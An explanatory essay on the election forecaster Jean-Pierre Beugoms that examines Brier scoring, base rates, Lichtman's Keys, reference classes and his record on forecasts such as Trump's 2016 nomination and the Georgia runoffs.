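# Jean-Pierre Beugoms on Forecasting: Base Rates, History and Updating

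## Who Beugoms is and how the forecasts are scored

Jean-Pierre Beugoms is a military historian and professional forecaster known mainly for his election forecasts. He was among the first superforecasters, the Good Judgment Project's name for its most accurate participants. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the project at the University of Pennsylvania. It competed in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers estimated the probabilities of political and economic events, and the organisers scored these estimates once the outcomes were known.

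Nearly all the public information about how Beugoms works comes from two sources. The organisational psychologist Adam Grant interviewed him twice in the summer of 2019 and made him a leading example in a chapter of *Think Again* (2021) on the pleasure of finding out that one was wrong. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the research project, published an interview with him around the time the book appeared.

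Beugoms started forecasting as a hobby. He told Good Judgment that he began tracking his forecasts systematically after the 1994 US midterm elections, and that he also recorded pundits' forecasts to show that his were better. He trained as a historian, and his Temple University dissertation, *The Logistics of the United States Army, 1812–1821* (Beugoms, 2018), studied how the army acquired and moved its supplies in the War of 1812 and the years after it. Grant notes that Beugoms has no background in polling or statistics.

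Beugoms heard of the Good Judgment Project from the blog of Nate Silver, the election statistician, and joined in 2011 to find out whether he was as good at geopolitics as he suspected. The first season had already begun, so the project gave him the average score on the questions that had closed before he joined. That put him somewhere in the middle of a group of about 270 forecasters, and he went on to finish second.

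According to *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014), the project randomly assigned volunteers to twelve experimental conditions, which differed in training and in how much contact people had with other forecasters. After the first season, it used their results to put the five best forecasters from each condition, 60 people in all, into five teams of 12. Beugoms joined one of these teams. He had placed second in his group, which is consistent with a top-five cut-off, though he does not say which condition the group belonged to.

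When the commercial company started in the autumn of 2015, it invited Beugoms to forecast professionally. There he could also answer questions about US policy, which IARPA's tournament had left out. He says he found the omission frustrating because American elections, military operations and domestic policy were the subjects he enjoyed most.

### What a tournament question looks like

The tournaments included more than 20,000 forecasters, 500 questions and a million forecasts over the four years, according to *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, 2023). One question from the first season asked whether Silvio Berlusconi, then Italy's prime minister, would resign, lose a vote or otherwise leave office before 1 January 2012.

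The date matters because every prime minister leaves office eventually, so a commentator who says only that Berlusconi is finished can never be wrong. The list of ways to leave office matters too, because without it people could argue afterwards about whether a negotiated departure counted. With a deadline and an outcome that anyone can check, two people who disagree about Italian politics will still agree on who forecast it better. Television pundits, whom Beugoms tried to score in the 1990s, are hard to score because they seldom give a deadline or a checkable outcome.

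Mellers and colleagues report that questions stayed open for between 2 and 418 days, with an average of 102, and that forecasters could change their numbers as often as they liked until a question closed. Most questions had two possible answers, and some had three to five. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that the organisers chose questions to which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, generally about events more than a month and less than a year away. The scores therefore measure skill on moderately uncertain questions over a period of months, and provide little evidence of skill on near-certainties or the distant future.

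Participants answered with a probability. Their forecasts can be checked for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they gave a 70% chance will happen. The rest will not, so a 70% forecast is not wrong just because the event fails to happen. Establishing calibration takes many forecasts, and a single election provides almost no evidence of it.

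Calibration is also fairly easy to achieve. Suppose incumbents in some country have won 14 of the last 20 presidential elections. The base rate, meaning how often an outcome has occurred in a set of comparable past cases, is then 70%. A forecaster who gives every future incumbent a 70% chance will be well calibrated if the pattern holds, but won't be able to identify which incumbents are likely to lose. That requires giving probabilities above 70% to incumbents who will win and below 70% to those who will lose, an ability researchers call discrimination or resolution.

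### The Brier score

The project's main measure, the Brier score, depends on both abilities. It is the squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened, added up over the possible outcomes:

Brier score = Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here fᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to outcome i, and oᵢ is 1 if that outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. In this form the score runs from 0, which is perfect, to 2, for being certain of something that turns out false. Some sites and papers count only the "yes" term of a yes-or-no question, which halves every score, so scores from different sources are comparable only if they use the same scale.

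Take an invented question: will the governing party keep its majority at the election on 1 June?

| Probability given to "yes" | Score if the party keeps its majority | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | (0.5 − 1)² + (0.5 − 0)² = 0.50 | (0.5 − 0)² + (0.5 − 1)² = 0.50 |
| 70% | (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18 | (0.7 − 0)² + (0.3 − 1)² = 0.98 |
| 95% | (0.95 − 1)² + (0.05 − 0)² = 0.005 | (0.95 − 0)² + (0.05 − 1)² = 1.805 |

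A forecaster who goes from 70% to 95% improves the score by 0.175 if the party holds on and worsens it by 0.825 if it doesn't. The change therefore improves the expected score only if the party's true chance of holding on is above 82.5%.

Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, without shading it up or down. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". If the true chance is p and the forecaster says f, the expected score on a yes-or-no question is 2p(1 − p) + 2(f − p)². The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and the second is a penalty that is zero only when f equals p. With a true chance of 70%, a forecaster can expect 0.42 by saying 70%, 0.50 by saying 50% and 0.545 by saying 95%.

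The project averaged these scores over every day a question was open and then across questions, so reaching 95% two months early improved a forecaster's score much more than reaching it in the final week. Kokotajlo reports that spreading the odds evenly over all the answers would have scored 0.53 in the second season, while that season's best superforecaster scored 0.14. Someone who always said 80% and was right 80% of the time would score 0.32.

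### What teammates add

Beugoms gives his teammates a lot of the credit. Two of them, Sandy Sillman and Tim Minto, ranked first in the tournament's first and third years, and he says he learned a great deal from them. He told Good Judgment that he could not see how to maintain his current level without criticism from other superforecasters, and that reading skilled forecasters' explanations had rescued his Brier score many times.

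One such exchange is still public on Good Judgment Open, a forecasting site where participants post their reasoning. In November 2015, Beugoms explained why he expected Donald Trump to win the Republican nomination and gave Ted Cruz a 2% chance. Another forecaster replied that the analysis had persuaded them to raise their own estimate for Trump, but that Beugoms was underrating Cruz. Beugoms agreed and raised Cruz's chances by a few percentage points.

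The project's experiment tested something close to his claim. In the first season, Mellers and colleagues had some volunteers forecast alone, while others forecast alone but could see the distribution of the crowd's forecasts. A third group worked in teams of up to 25 and could discuss their reasons on a website. If teams helped only by showing people what others thought, the forecasters who saw the crowd's forecasts should have done about as well as the teams.

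Among people with no training in probability or scenarios, team members forecast better than both those who worked alone and those who saw the crowd's numbers. In the last week of a question, people working alone had an average score of 0.31, those who saw the crowd's numbers 0.30, and team members 0.22. The three scores had been almost the same in the first week (0.44, 0.42 and 0.42), so the benefit seems to have come as people had time to find things out and argue about them. This fits Beugoms's view that the reasons and the criticism are what help. However, team members were also taught to explain their forecasts and criticise each other's, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the discussion from that of the coaching.

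It is harder to say how much the elite teams helped someone like Beugoms. In the second season, superforecasters scored 0.07 in the last week of a question, against 0.16 for ordinary teams, but the project had picked the superforecasters for their accuracy. The published comparison therefore cannot show how much of the gap came from talent and how much from working in an elite team. Beugoms has no doubt that he improved considerably after the first year and could not have done so alone, and he may well be right.

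### What the record can prove

The firmest fact in Beugoms's record is his second place out of 270, but luck may have contributed, because someone had to finish second and only 85 questions closed in the first season. The average scores he started with pulled his total towards the middle, so he must have done very well on the questions he answered himself. They also meant that he answered fewer questions, which leaves more room for luck.

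Results for the whole pool make luck a less likely explanation. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), a study from the same project covering 743 participants and 199 events, found that forecasting skill was "surprisingly consistent over time". Kokotajlo reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. Mellers and colleagues saw no sign that the first group fell back towards the average in its second season, although its members were by then working in elite teams, where helping each other could have hidden some decline. A person whom the project selected after the first year was probably skilled. Neither Beugoms nor the company has said whether he kept his status in any later year.

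Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, describe such contests as a way to learn who is more accurate "on which topics". Beugoms placed second on IARPA's questions, which did not cover American elections. His standing as an election forecaster so depends heavily on his work since 2015, for which the public evidence is a set of individual forecasts.

Grant writes that Beugoms "might be the world's best election forecaster". He supports this judgement with a few striking calls but does not compare Beugoms's scores with those of other election forecasters. He had gone looking for people who enjoy discovering their mistakes, and a colleague sent him to Beugoms, so the cases in the chapter are meant to illustrate a lesson. In one, the British referendum on leaving the European Union, Beugoms stayed near 50% while most competitors thought Leave had little chance. A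 forecast of 50% scores 0.50 whatever the result, which is good only relative to other forecasts. A rival who gave Leave 25% would have scored a worse 1.125.

Good Judgment sells forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in Beugoms's reputation, and its interview with him ends with an invitation to book a consultation. Even so, Beugoms admits in the interview that he did poorly on the 2019 British general election and should have been more cautious about the US House of Representatives in 2020. Grant also reports that Beugoms abandoned a correct forecast of the 2016 presidential result. Including these mistakes makes both accounts more believable, but they are still incomplete, and the interview contains very few actual probabilities. For 2020, Beugoms says he gave his "highest probability" to the Democrats winning the presidency, the Senate and the House together. If he was choosing among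 several combinations, that could mean 40% or 90%, and nobody can score the forecast without knowing which.

A lifetime Brier score would help, but neither Beugoms nor the company appears to have published one. Other forecasters do publish theirs. For example, the forecasting group Samotsvety's *Team achievements* page lists Jared Leibowich's score on Good Judgment Open as 0.22, against a median of 0.303. The median is needed for comparison because a low score may only mean that the questions were easy.

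Even a figure like that has limits. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) points out that a forecaster could improve a relative score by opening puppet accounts and having them forecast badly. Nothing suggests that Beugoms or Leibowich has done this, but how much a comparative score reveals depends on the quality of the competition. A lifetime average also wouldn't reveal much about where the accuracy came from. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) explains that the usual methods for splitting a Brier score into calibration and discrimination assume repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain, and do not carry over easily to a mixture of topics and time spans. Beugoms has forecast elections, wars, voter turnout and campaign spending. He seems to have given no long interview since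 the one with Good Judgment, so his own account of how he forecasts stops around 2021.

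## Making a first estimate from history and base rates

The earliest forecast that Beugoms has explained concerns the 1996 presidential election. He told Good Judgment that after Republicans took control of Congress in the 1994 midterms, nearly every pundit wrote off Bill Clinton's chances of a second term. He wondered how they could be so confident. Then he found *Keys to the White House*, a book in which the historian Allan Lichtman explains how to predict presidential elections without polls. Using Lichtman's system, he concluded that Clinton, who went on to win, was in a much stronger position than the pundits realised.

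### How the Keys work

Lichtman developed the Keys in 1981 with Vladimir Keilis-Borok, a Russian geophysicist who worked on earthquake prediction. They studied every presidential election from 1860 to 1980, looking for conditions that distinguished the years when the party in the White House won from the years when it lost. The current version has 13 statements, each of which favours the party in power if it is true. Lichtman predicts that the party will win if five or fewer are false, and lose if six or more are. He believes voters judge how well a party has governed, so he ignores the campaign and polls comparing the two main candidates.

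In April 1996, The Christian Science Monitor's *THE 13 KEYS TO THE PRESIDENCY* listed four keys as false for Clinton. Lichtman's final count added a fifth, the third-party key. Ross Perot was running again that year.

| Key | What has to be true | Clinton in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Party mandate | The party has more House seats than after the previous midterms | False |
| 2. Contest | Nobody seriously contests the party's nomination | True |
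| 3. Incumbency | The sitting president is the candidate | True |
| 4. Third party | No third-party campaign is significant | False |
| 5. Short-term economy | There is no recession during the campaign | True |
| 6. Long-term economy | Growth per head at least matches the average of the last two terms | True |
| 7. Policy change | The administration has made major changes in policy | False |
| 8. Social unrest | There has been no sustained unrest | True |
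| 9. Scandal | No major scandal has tainted the administration | True |
| 10. Foreign failure | There has been no major failure abroad | True |
| 11. Foreign success | There has been a major success abroad | False |
| 12. Incumbent charisma | The party's candidate is charismatic or a national hero | False |
| 13. Challenger charisma | The challenger is neither | True |

Clinton lost only one of the 13 keys in Lichtman's system because of the midterm defeat, which the pundits treated as decisive. Beugoms has not published his own scoring, so it isn't clear which other keys he thought Clinton would hold.

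In Lichtman's data, sitting presidents ran for another term 21 times between 1860 and 1992 and won 14 times (67%). In 16 of those elections the president's party had lost the first key, as Clinton's had, and the president won nine (56%). Without the four presidents who also faced a serious fight for the nomination, the record is nine wins in 12 (75%). Each of these groups is a reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster calculates a base rate. In late 1994 nobody knew whether another Democrat would challenge Clinton, so 56% was the best of the three starting points, and it put his chances at slightly better than even.

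### How far to trust the Keys

The Keys match the winner of the popular vote in all 31 elections from 1860 to 1980. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Lichtman and Keilis-Borok chose the keys to fit those elections. According to an article from INFORMS (2012), the American operations-research society, they first picked the variable that most improved the predictions, then the one that improved them most when added to the first, and so on. With a long list of candidate variables and only 31 results to match, a very good fit is likely even if some of the keys don't influence voters.

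The threshold is especially uncertain because it depends on the only four of the 31 elections with five or six false keys, those of 1888, 1892, 1912 and 1948. Clinton finished with five. The two earlier candidates with five were Harry Truman, who won in 1948, and Grover Cleveland, who won the popular vote in 1888 but lost the presidency.

A single judgement could also have changed the 1996 prediction. An independent counsel was already investigating Clinton's part in the Whitewater property venture, and anyone who considered that a major scandal would have counted six false keys and predicted defeat. Lichtman (2024), in *The Keys to the White House*, accepts that some answers need the kind of judgement historians make about the past. He defines each key explicitly and requires himself to apply the same standards to every election, which helps, but people can still score the keys differently.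 The Week's *The science of predicting elections* quotes Rich Lewis, a Pennsylvania columnist who scored the Keys himself before the 2012 election. He found only seven true for Barack Obama, which meant defeat, while Lichtman found ten true and correctly predicted that Obama would win.

Lichtman's predictions since 1984 are a better test because he made them in advance. He has been right in nine of 11 elections, whether one counts the popular vote or the presidency. In 2000 he predicted a win for Al Gore, who won only the popular vote. In 2016 he predicted a win for Donald Trump, who won only the presidency, so the two predictions can't both be counted as correct by the same measure.

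Counting correct calls is a crude measure of forecasting skill. PollyVote's *Keys to the White House*, a page from an election-forecasting project, quotes the statistician Andrew Gelman and three co-authors as saying that anyone can call a landslide, while calling a near-tie deserves no more credit than calling a coin flip. *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), a post on Gelman's blog, lists 1996 among the elections it would be ridiculous to treat as a coin flip. Lichtman published his 1996 prediction only that October, when other methods already pointed the same way. Emory University's *Abramowitz predicts Clinton re-election, `time' a factor* (1996) describes one such model, which favoured Clinton partly because his party had held the White House for only four years. The credit Beugoms deserves therefore depends on how soon after the midterms he reached his view,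 and he gives no date.

The bigger limitation for a forecaster is that the Keys give no probabilities, so a party with no false keys and a party with five get the same prediction. As a partial remedy, PollyVote describes using the number of true keys to estimate the party's popular vote share, with an average error of about two points. A forecaster could turn that estimate into a probability, but Beugoms does not mention doing this. From what he says, he used the Keys to decide that the consensus was too pessimistic about Clinton, which is a more modest use than predicting the winner.

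Lichtman's 2024 prediction was wrong under either definition, because Donald Trump won both the popular vote and the presidency. Before the election, American University, where Lichtman teaches, reported that he had found eight keys true and three false and predicted that Kamala Harris would win. Two foreign-policy keys could still change, but even if both had gone against her, only five keys would have been false.

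Scripps News' *Allan Lichtman analyzes where his 'keys to the White House' went wrong* reports that Lichtman admitted the error but blamed disinformation and the Democrats' public attacks on Joe Biden rather than the keys. He also said that no president had ever won the primaries and then withdrawn so late. In December 2023, he had written that the party would lose the contest key if Biden did not run. After Biden withdrew, he counted the key as true because the delegates had united behind Harris. Marking it false would still have left her one key short of a predicted defeat, but the change shows how much room the system leaves for judgement. One miss does not make the system worthless. A Harris loss would have been unremarkable if Lichtman had given her a 75% chance of winning, but he gave no number.

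### When to leave a base rate

One of the forecasts that Grant praises went against a strong base rate. Beugoms correctly predicted that Senegal's sitting president would lose an election, although re-election rates were extremely high and other forecasters expected a decisive win. Grant doesn't give the year, but it was almost certainly 2012, when Abdoulaye Wade lost to Macky Sall, because Beugoms had joined the tournament the year before and no sitting president of Senegal has lost since. Neither man has published the probability Beugoms gave or his reasons.

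An invented example shows how such a forecast can be reasonable. Suppose incumbents lose 15% of comparable elections, and the opposition parties have just united behind one candidate. Suppose too that oppositions unite in 60% of the elections that incumbents lose and in 10% of those they win. In 100 comparable elections, the incumbent loses 15, and the opposition unites in 9 of them. The incumbent wins the other 85, and the opposition unites in 8.5 of those. So when the opposition unites, the incumbent loses 9 of 17.5 elections, or about 51%.

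The same calculation is quicker with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × how many times likelier the evidence is if the incumbent will lose

The odds of defeat start at 15 to 85, or 0.18. Multiplying by six gives 1.06, which is again a probability of about 51%. Someone who ignored the base rate and looked only at the six-to-one evidence would say 86%.

The hard part is choosing the six. If the right figure is three, the chance of defeat is 35%, and if it is ten, the chance is 64%. There are rarely enough similar elections to determine the figure, so the forecaster has to use judgment. Forecasters can also easily count the same evidence twice. If protests grow because the opposition has united, the protests are not a second, independent reason to expect defeat.

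In *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*, Ryan Beck, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, suggests asking whether the underlying conditions have changed dramatically, and keeping the base rate if in doubt. His example is inflation after the outbreak of COVID-19. American inflation had exceeded 5% in 15 of the previous 73 years but in none of the last 30, so a forecaster could have started anywhere between 0% and about 20%. Few of those years included anything like a pandemic, and the base rates turned out to be a poor guide. Beck admits that he stayed too close to them. Changed conditions are much easier to recognise afterwards, so there is reason to be cautious about using the Senegal forecast as a model. One success is not enough to tell whether Beugoms had identified a real change or had taken a risk that paid off.

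### Choosing a reference class in Georgia

Beugoms gives much more of his reasoning for the two Georgia runoffs of January 2021, which decided control of the US Senate. No candidate had won a majority in either race in November 2020, so the top two in each went to a runoff. The Democrats, Raphael Warnock and Jon Ossoff, both had to win for their party to take the Senate. Beugoms correctly predicted that they would. He says that pundits and prediction markets had mostly dismissed the possibility.

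The runoffs had two obvious reference classes, typical off-cycle elections and the November election. In a typical off-cycle election, many Democrats would stay at home and the Republicans would have the advantage. The Democrats had a good chance if the runoffs were a continuation of November, since Biden had just won the state with a strong turnout of Black voters. Beugoms started from the November results. He considered Warnock a slight favourite and gave Ossoff about a 50% chance, and he saw the low turnout typical of off-cycle elections as the main threat to both.

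Those starting odds did not yet favour a double win. If "slight favourite" means 55% and the two races were independent, the chance of winning both was about 28%. The races were closely linked, because the same people were voting in both on the same day, but the chance still could not exceed Ossoff's 50%. Beugoms needed further evidence to expect both to win, and he lists several pieces:

- Polls and early voting suggested that this would not be a typical Georgia runoff.
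- Trump was not on the ballot, which he thought would reduce Republican turnout.
- The dispute over $2,000 relief cheques gave infrequent voters a concrete reason to vote Democrat. He calls this the "final, decisive factor".

The early voting figures are the best evidence for his choice of reference class, because they came from the runoffs themselves. The point about Trump is less straightforward, because it makes January different from November. Beugoms was therefore treating the runoffs as a continuation of November for Democrats but not for Republicans, and he may have been right to do so. He also says he should have expected Republican turnout to be much higher in 2020 than in 2018, when, as in January, Trump was not on the ballot. But Biden wasn't on the ballot in January either, and a forecaster who counts only the absence that helps one side will get a biased answer. Beugoms was also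 explaining a success after the event, and he does not give his final probability.

Every event belongs to many classes, and Beck quotes the logician John Venn on the difficulty of choosing between them. A narrower class resembles the case at hand more closely but contains fewer examples. A forecaster can also choose a class whose definition guarantees the answer. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021) describes an article that gave Trump a 3% chance of winning in 2016 after placing him among candidates who are good with the media but "could never be president", a class that by definition had no winners.

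*Base Rates and Reference Classes* recommends using the simplest classes available or averaging over several. In Georgia, a forecaster could have averaged by giving each class a weight. Suppose Ossoff had a 20% chance if the runoff was typical and a 60% chance if it was a continuation of November. A forecaster who thought the two equally likely would have given him 40%. If early voting then made a continuation 90% likely, the forecast would rise to 56%. Beugoms doesn't say whether he calculated anything like this, but it would have let him lean towards November without discarding the older pattern.

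### What a historian's training adds

In his dissertation on army logistics, Beugoms uses letters, army registers and local histories to reconstruct the careers of quartermasters, the officers in charge of supply. He argues that the officer corps began to professionalize during the War of 1812, decades earlier than historians had long thought. Neither he nor Grant connects this research to Beugoms's forecasting.

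Beugoms told Good Judgment that in 1991 he correctly predicted that General Norman Schwarzkopf would attack the Iraqi army with a "left hook", while the media expected a landing from the sea. He also says he predicted that NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia would succeed, when pundits were saying that nobody could win a war from 10,000 feet. He gives no reasons or probabilities for either forecast. The first came before he began keeping systematic records, and both are successes that he chose to mention, so they are weak evidence of how often he was right about wars or whether his training helped.

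Grant thinks being a military historian helps Beugoms because he has no stake in the way statisticians have always done things. That reason would apply to anyone outside statistics. A stronger argument for history would be that historians know more past cases and can better judge which ones are comparable. This seems plausible, but nobody has tested it on Beugoms.

The Good Judgment Project tested whether teaching people to use comparison classes, its term for reference classes, makes them more accurate. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report the results for all four seasons in *Developing expert political judgment*. The project randomly assigned volunteers to a control group or to less than an hour of training on base rates, updating, averaging, statistical models and common biases. In the first season, a separate group learned to think through scenarios instead.

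| Season | Trained | Untrained | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 119 in probability, 113 in scenarios | 152 | 10% and 11% |
| 2012–13 | 205 | 194 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 97 | 116 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 131 | 102 | 7% |

These are useful gains for an hour's work, and they appeared in every season. The comparison covers only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a season, so we learn little from it about volunteers who lost interest. The training taught several things together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the gain came from base rates. The scenario group did just as well in the first season, so base rates were not the only thing that helped.

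To look at the parts separately, Chang and colleagues asked trained forecasters in the fourth season to tick which of ten principles they had used in explaining a forecast. Across 6,714 explanations, using comparison classes was most clearly linked to better scores. Principles about politics, such as studying the powerful players and relevant institutions, showed no such benefit. The researchers scored each forecast against others on the same question, so easy questions don't explain the result. However, forecasters chose which principles to use, and those who looked for comparison classes may have been better forecasters anyway.

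The finding about politics doesn't show how useful historical expertise is either, because a short online module is very different from a doctorate. But the finding suggests that background knowledge helps most when a forecaster uses it to find comparable cases and count them. Beugoms has not said whether he was in one of the trained groups.

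## Testing the consensus and revising the forecast

When Donald Trump announced his candidacy in June 2015, Beugoms gave him a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. By mid-September Beugoms had raised his estimate above 50%, and on 18 November, eight months before the party's convention, he put it at 68%. Nate Silver's estimate at the time was 6%. Trump won the nomination, and Grant uses the forecast as his main example of how Beugoms works.

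The 68% figure is well documented. Beugoms posted it on Good Judgment Open the day after the question opened. Another forecaster on the site praised it in the International Business Times article *Just-world bias has twisted media coverage of the Donald Trump campaign* in March 2016, while the primaries were still under way. The two earlier figures are less certain because Grant gives no source for them. They probably come from his interviews with Beugoms four years later.

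### From 2% to 68%

Trump's rise in the August polls prompted Beugoms to question his first estimate. He decided that 2% had been understandable given what he knew in June, and Grant thinks this made the estimate easier to abandon. Beugoms then listed pundits' arguments that Trump couldn't win and looked for evidence against them. He had reached much the same conclusion, so he was also testing his own forecast.

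Many people argued that Trump was a factional candidate with narrow appeal. Beugoms checked the polls and found that Trump was popular across key groups of Republican voters. This mattered because the field was crowded. Suppose a candidate leads with 30% while many rivals share the other 70%. If the field narrows to two and the leader picks up only a tenth of that 70%, he ends with 37% and loses. If his appeal is broad and he picks up 35% of it, he ends with 54.5% and wins. His early lead is the same in both cases, so a forecaster has to look at where the support comes from.

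Pundits also liked to compare Trump with Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, who had surged in the previous Republican contest and then collapsed. The writer in International Business Times thought the pundits had chosen the wrong reference class, because by the winter of 2015 Trump had led for far longer than either of them had and had broader support across the party.

Beugoms also gave weight to factors that polls measure badly. He listed "Mastery at manipulating the media", name recognition, and a winning issue in immigration and the border wall. These are harder to check than a poll, and name recognition does not always lead to a win. Rudy Giuliani led the national Republican polls for most of 2007, partly because voters already knew him, but won no primaries.

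Grant doesn't say how much each of these considerations moved the forecast, but the total change was very large. A 2% chance means odds of 1 to 49, so for the forecast to reach even odds, the evidence Beugoms found over the summer had to be 49 times as likely if Trump was going to win the nomination as if he was going to lose it. Going from 50% to 68% required evidence only about twice as likely if he was going to win. A few months of good polls showing broad support might justify a factor of about 10, which would take a forecaster from 10% to just over 50%. Part of Beugoms's revision was therefore probably a correction of a first estimate that was too low.

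### How much credit the forecast deserves

The Brier scores below treat the question as a simple yes or no on whether Trump would be the nominee.

| Forecast | Chance given to Trump | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Beugoms, June 2015 | 2% | 1.92 |
| Silver, November 2015 | 6% | 1.77 |
| Beugoms, 18 November 2015 | 68% | 0.20 |

The actual question offered six named candidates and "none of the above", so Beugoms's score for that day depended on how he divided the other 32%, and would have been between about 0.12 and 0.20. The 2% did not worsen his score because the question opened only in November.

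The gap between 0.20 and 1.77 is large, but one question cannot establish skill. A loyal Trump supporter who gave him 99% without looking at any evidence would have scored 0.0002, much better than Beugoms. The pundits may also have been right about the odds, and an unlikely thing happened. The writer in International Business Times concedes that nobody can disprove this defence, since nobody can rerun the primaries a hundred times.

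Trump's victory is some evidence for the 68% forecast. Someone who thought in November 2015 that 68% and 6% were equally credible estimates should have favoured 68% by about 11 to 1 after he won. But that calculation is valid only for a forecast chosen in advance. Grant chose this one knowing the outcome, and on a site with many forecasters, some were likely to give Trump high odds whatever their ability. The better evidence for Beugoms is that he gave checkable reasons at the time and that at least one of them, the breadth of Trump's support, was a good one.

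### Switching to Clinton

In the spring of 2016, Beugoms was forecasting that Trump would beat Hillary Clinton. He regarded the media coverage of her emails as a red flag and kept his forecast for two more months. By the summer he was losing sleep over the prospect of a Trump presidency, and he changed his forecast to Clinton. He told Grant that the change was a way of "trying to deal with this unpleasant forecast".

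Beugoms blames desirability bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more likely because one wants it. He hadn't wanted Trump to win the nomination either, but he says he cared more then about being the best forecaster. That ambition was evidently not enough once the presidency was at stake. Kjirste Morrell, another leading forecaster whom Grant interviewed, had similar trouble. She knew Trump could win but didn't want to think it likely, and she forecast a Clinton win.

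A writer in International Business Times argued that many commentators had underestimated Trump in the primaries because they found his success painful to accept, and warned that they might be wrong about the general election for the same reason. He recommended paying more attention to superforecasters and gave Beugoms as an example. A few months later, Beugoms made the mistake the writer had warned about.

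It is harder to say how bad the mistake was, because Grant gives no probabilities for either forecast. A move from 55% to 45% would be much less serious than one from 80% to 20%. There were also respectable reasons to favour Clinton. Silver gave her about a 70% chance the day before the election, and *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) points out that nobody will ever know whether that probability was right. If it was, Beugoms moved in the right direction for a bad reason and was then unlucky. He also gave his explanation three years later, when he knew that his first forecast had been correct. Still, only he knows his motives, and the explanation is unflattering to him, so I would not dismiss it.

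### Deciding in advance what would change the forecast

To avoid getting attached to a bad forecast, Beugoms lists the conditions under which it should hold and those under which he would change his mind when he first makes it. In the summer of 2016, he might have written that he would switch to Clinton if she led by six points in the Midwestern polls or if the email story disappeared from the news. He would not have listed a bad night's sleep as a reason to switch. Grant doesn't say whether Beugoms made a list for that election, so it is unclear whether he skipped the safeguard or it failed.

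A list like this also helps to check the current number. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate 60% and plans to go up to 70% if next month's polls improve, which seems as likely as not. The forecaster must then be prepared to drop to 50% if they don't improve, because today's forecast should equal the average of the forecasts one expects to hold later:

0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 50% = 60%

Someone who can think of news that would raise the forecast but none that would lower it should already have a higher number.

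Beugoms told Good Judgment that forecasters should question assumptions that have little or no evidence behind them. He called this the best way to find chances to stand out from the crowd, but said it works only for people who are good at evaluating evidence. That condition matters because most unpopular forecasts are unpopular for good reasons. Wanting to stand out can also distort a forecast. The Brier score rewards honest probabilities on average, but someone who cares only about finishing first may do better by exaggerating on a few questions and hoping to get lucky.

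He also advises people not to trust their gut. He has noticed that he does worse when he relies on snap judgments, and he thinks a forecast should come only from slow, deliberate reasoning. He offers no figures, though *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* lists time spent deliberating among the predictors of accuracy. According to Grant, Beugoms concentrated in 2016 on the forces that would let him predict a Clinton win. Slow reasoning would not necessarily have prevented that mistake, because a person can reason carefully and at length and still focus on one side.

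### The 2020 pre-mortem

Just before the 2020 election, Good Judgment's professional forecasters held a pre-mortem, an exercise in which they imagine that their forecast failed and explain why. Beugoms likes pre-mortems and had written them before, but this one did not lead him to change any of his forecasts. He told Good Judgment that he could have been wrong about Joe Biden's likely victory only if officials had suppressed votes in several battleground states or overturned the results. He expected the election to be a referendum on Trump, especially his handling of the pandemic.

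Biden won, but that list of dangers was too short. Beugoms says that Trump could have won the Electoral College with 66,000 more votes in the right states. Around 158 million people voted, so a small, ordinary polling error or slightly better Republican turnout could have made the forecast wrong without any suppression. The pre-mortem seems to have led him to focus on dramatic ways he could be wrong and overlook ordinary ones. He maintains that by every other measure the election was not that close, and that he would not change his presidential forecast even in hindsight. But the Electoral College decides who becomes president, so its margin matters most when judging that forecast.

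Beugoms does regret his forecast for the House of Representatives. The Democrats kept control, as he predicted, but the Republicans gained enough seats to finish only five short of a majority. He thinks his mistake was underestimating Republican turnout.

This regret is unusual because the forecast was correct and would have scored well. Beugoms treats the narrow margin as evidence that he was too confident, which is sensible because the margin is more informative than the win alone. If the only question in a pre-mortem is "what if the Democrats lose the House?", it is easy to dismiss when they start with a comfortable majority. Asking why they might lose a dozen seats would have pointed more directly to turnout. It would also have exposed a risk to his other forecasts, because the same Republican voters were choosing a president and senators.

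Grant cites research suggesting that people can become less overconfident by thinking of even one reason they might be wrong. Beugoms thought of a reason in 2020 but did not change his numbers. This doesn't prove that the exercise failed, because he may already have accounted for the risks. Without his probabilities for the House, it is impossible to tell how much he had accounted for them.

### How much updating helps

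Grant writes that the biggest driver of forecasters' success was how often they updated their beliefs, which had roughly triple the predictive power of intelligence. He reports that typical competitors updated about twice per question, while superforecasters updated more than four times.

The "triple" seems to come from *Superforecasting*, a 2015 book by Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, but the book makes a different claim. As Kokotajlo quotes it, the strongest predictor was "perpetual beta", meaning a person's commitment to "belief updating and self-improvement". This trait is broader than how often someone changes a forecast. Kokotajlo looked for the data behind the claim, or an explanation of how Tetlock had measured the trait, and found neither.

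Grant cites *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* for the importance of updating. It gives a correlation of −0.22 between intelligence and Brier scores (negative because lower scores are better). Atanasov and colleagues found a correlation of −0.32 for update frequency in a different sample from the same tournament. Frequency was therefore a somewhat better predictor than intelligence, but far from three times as good. When they put both into one statistical model, the two had almost equal weight.

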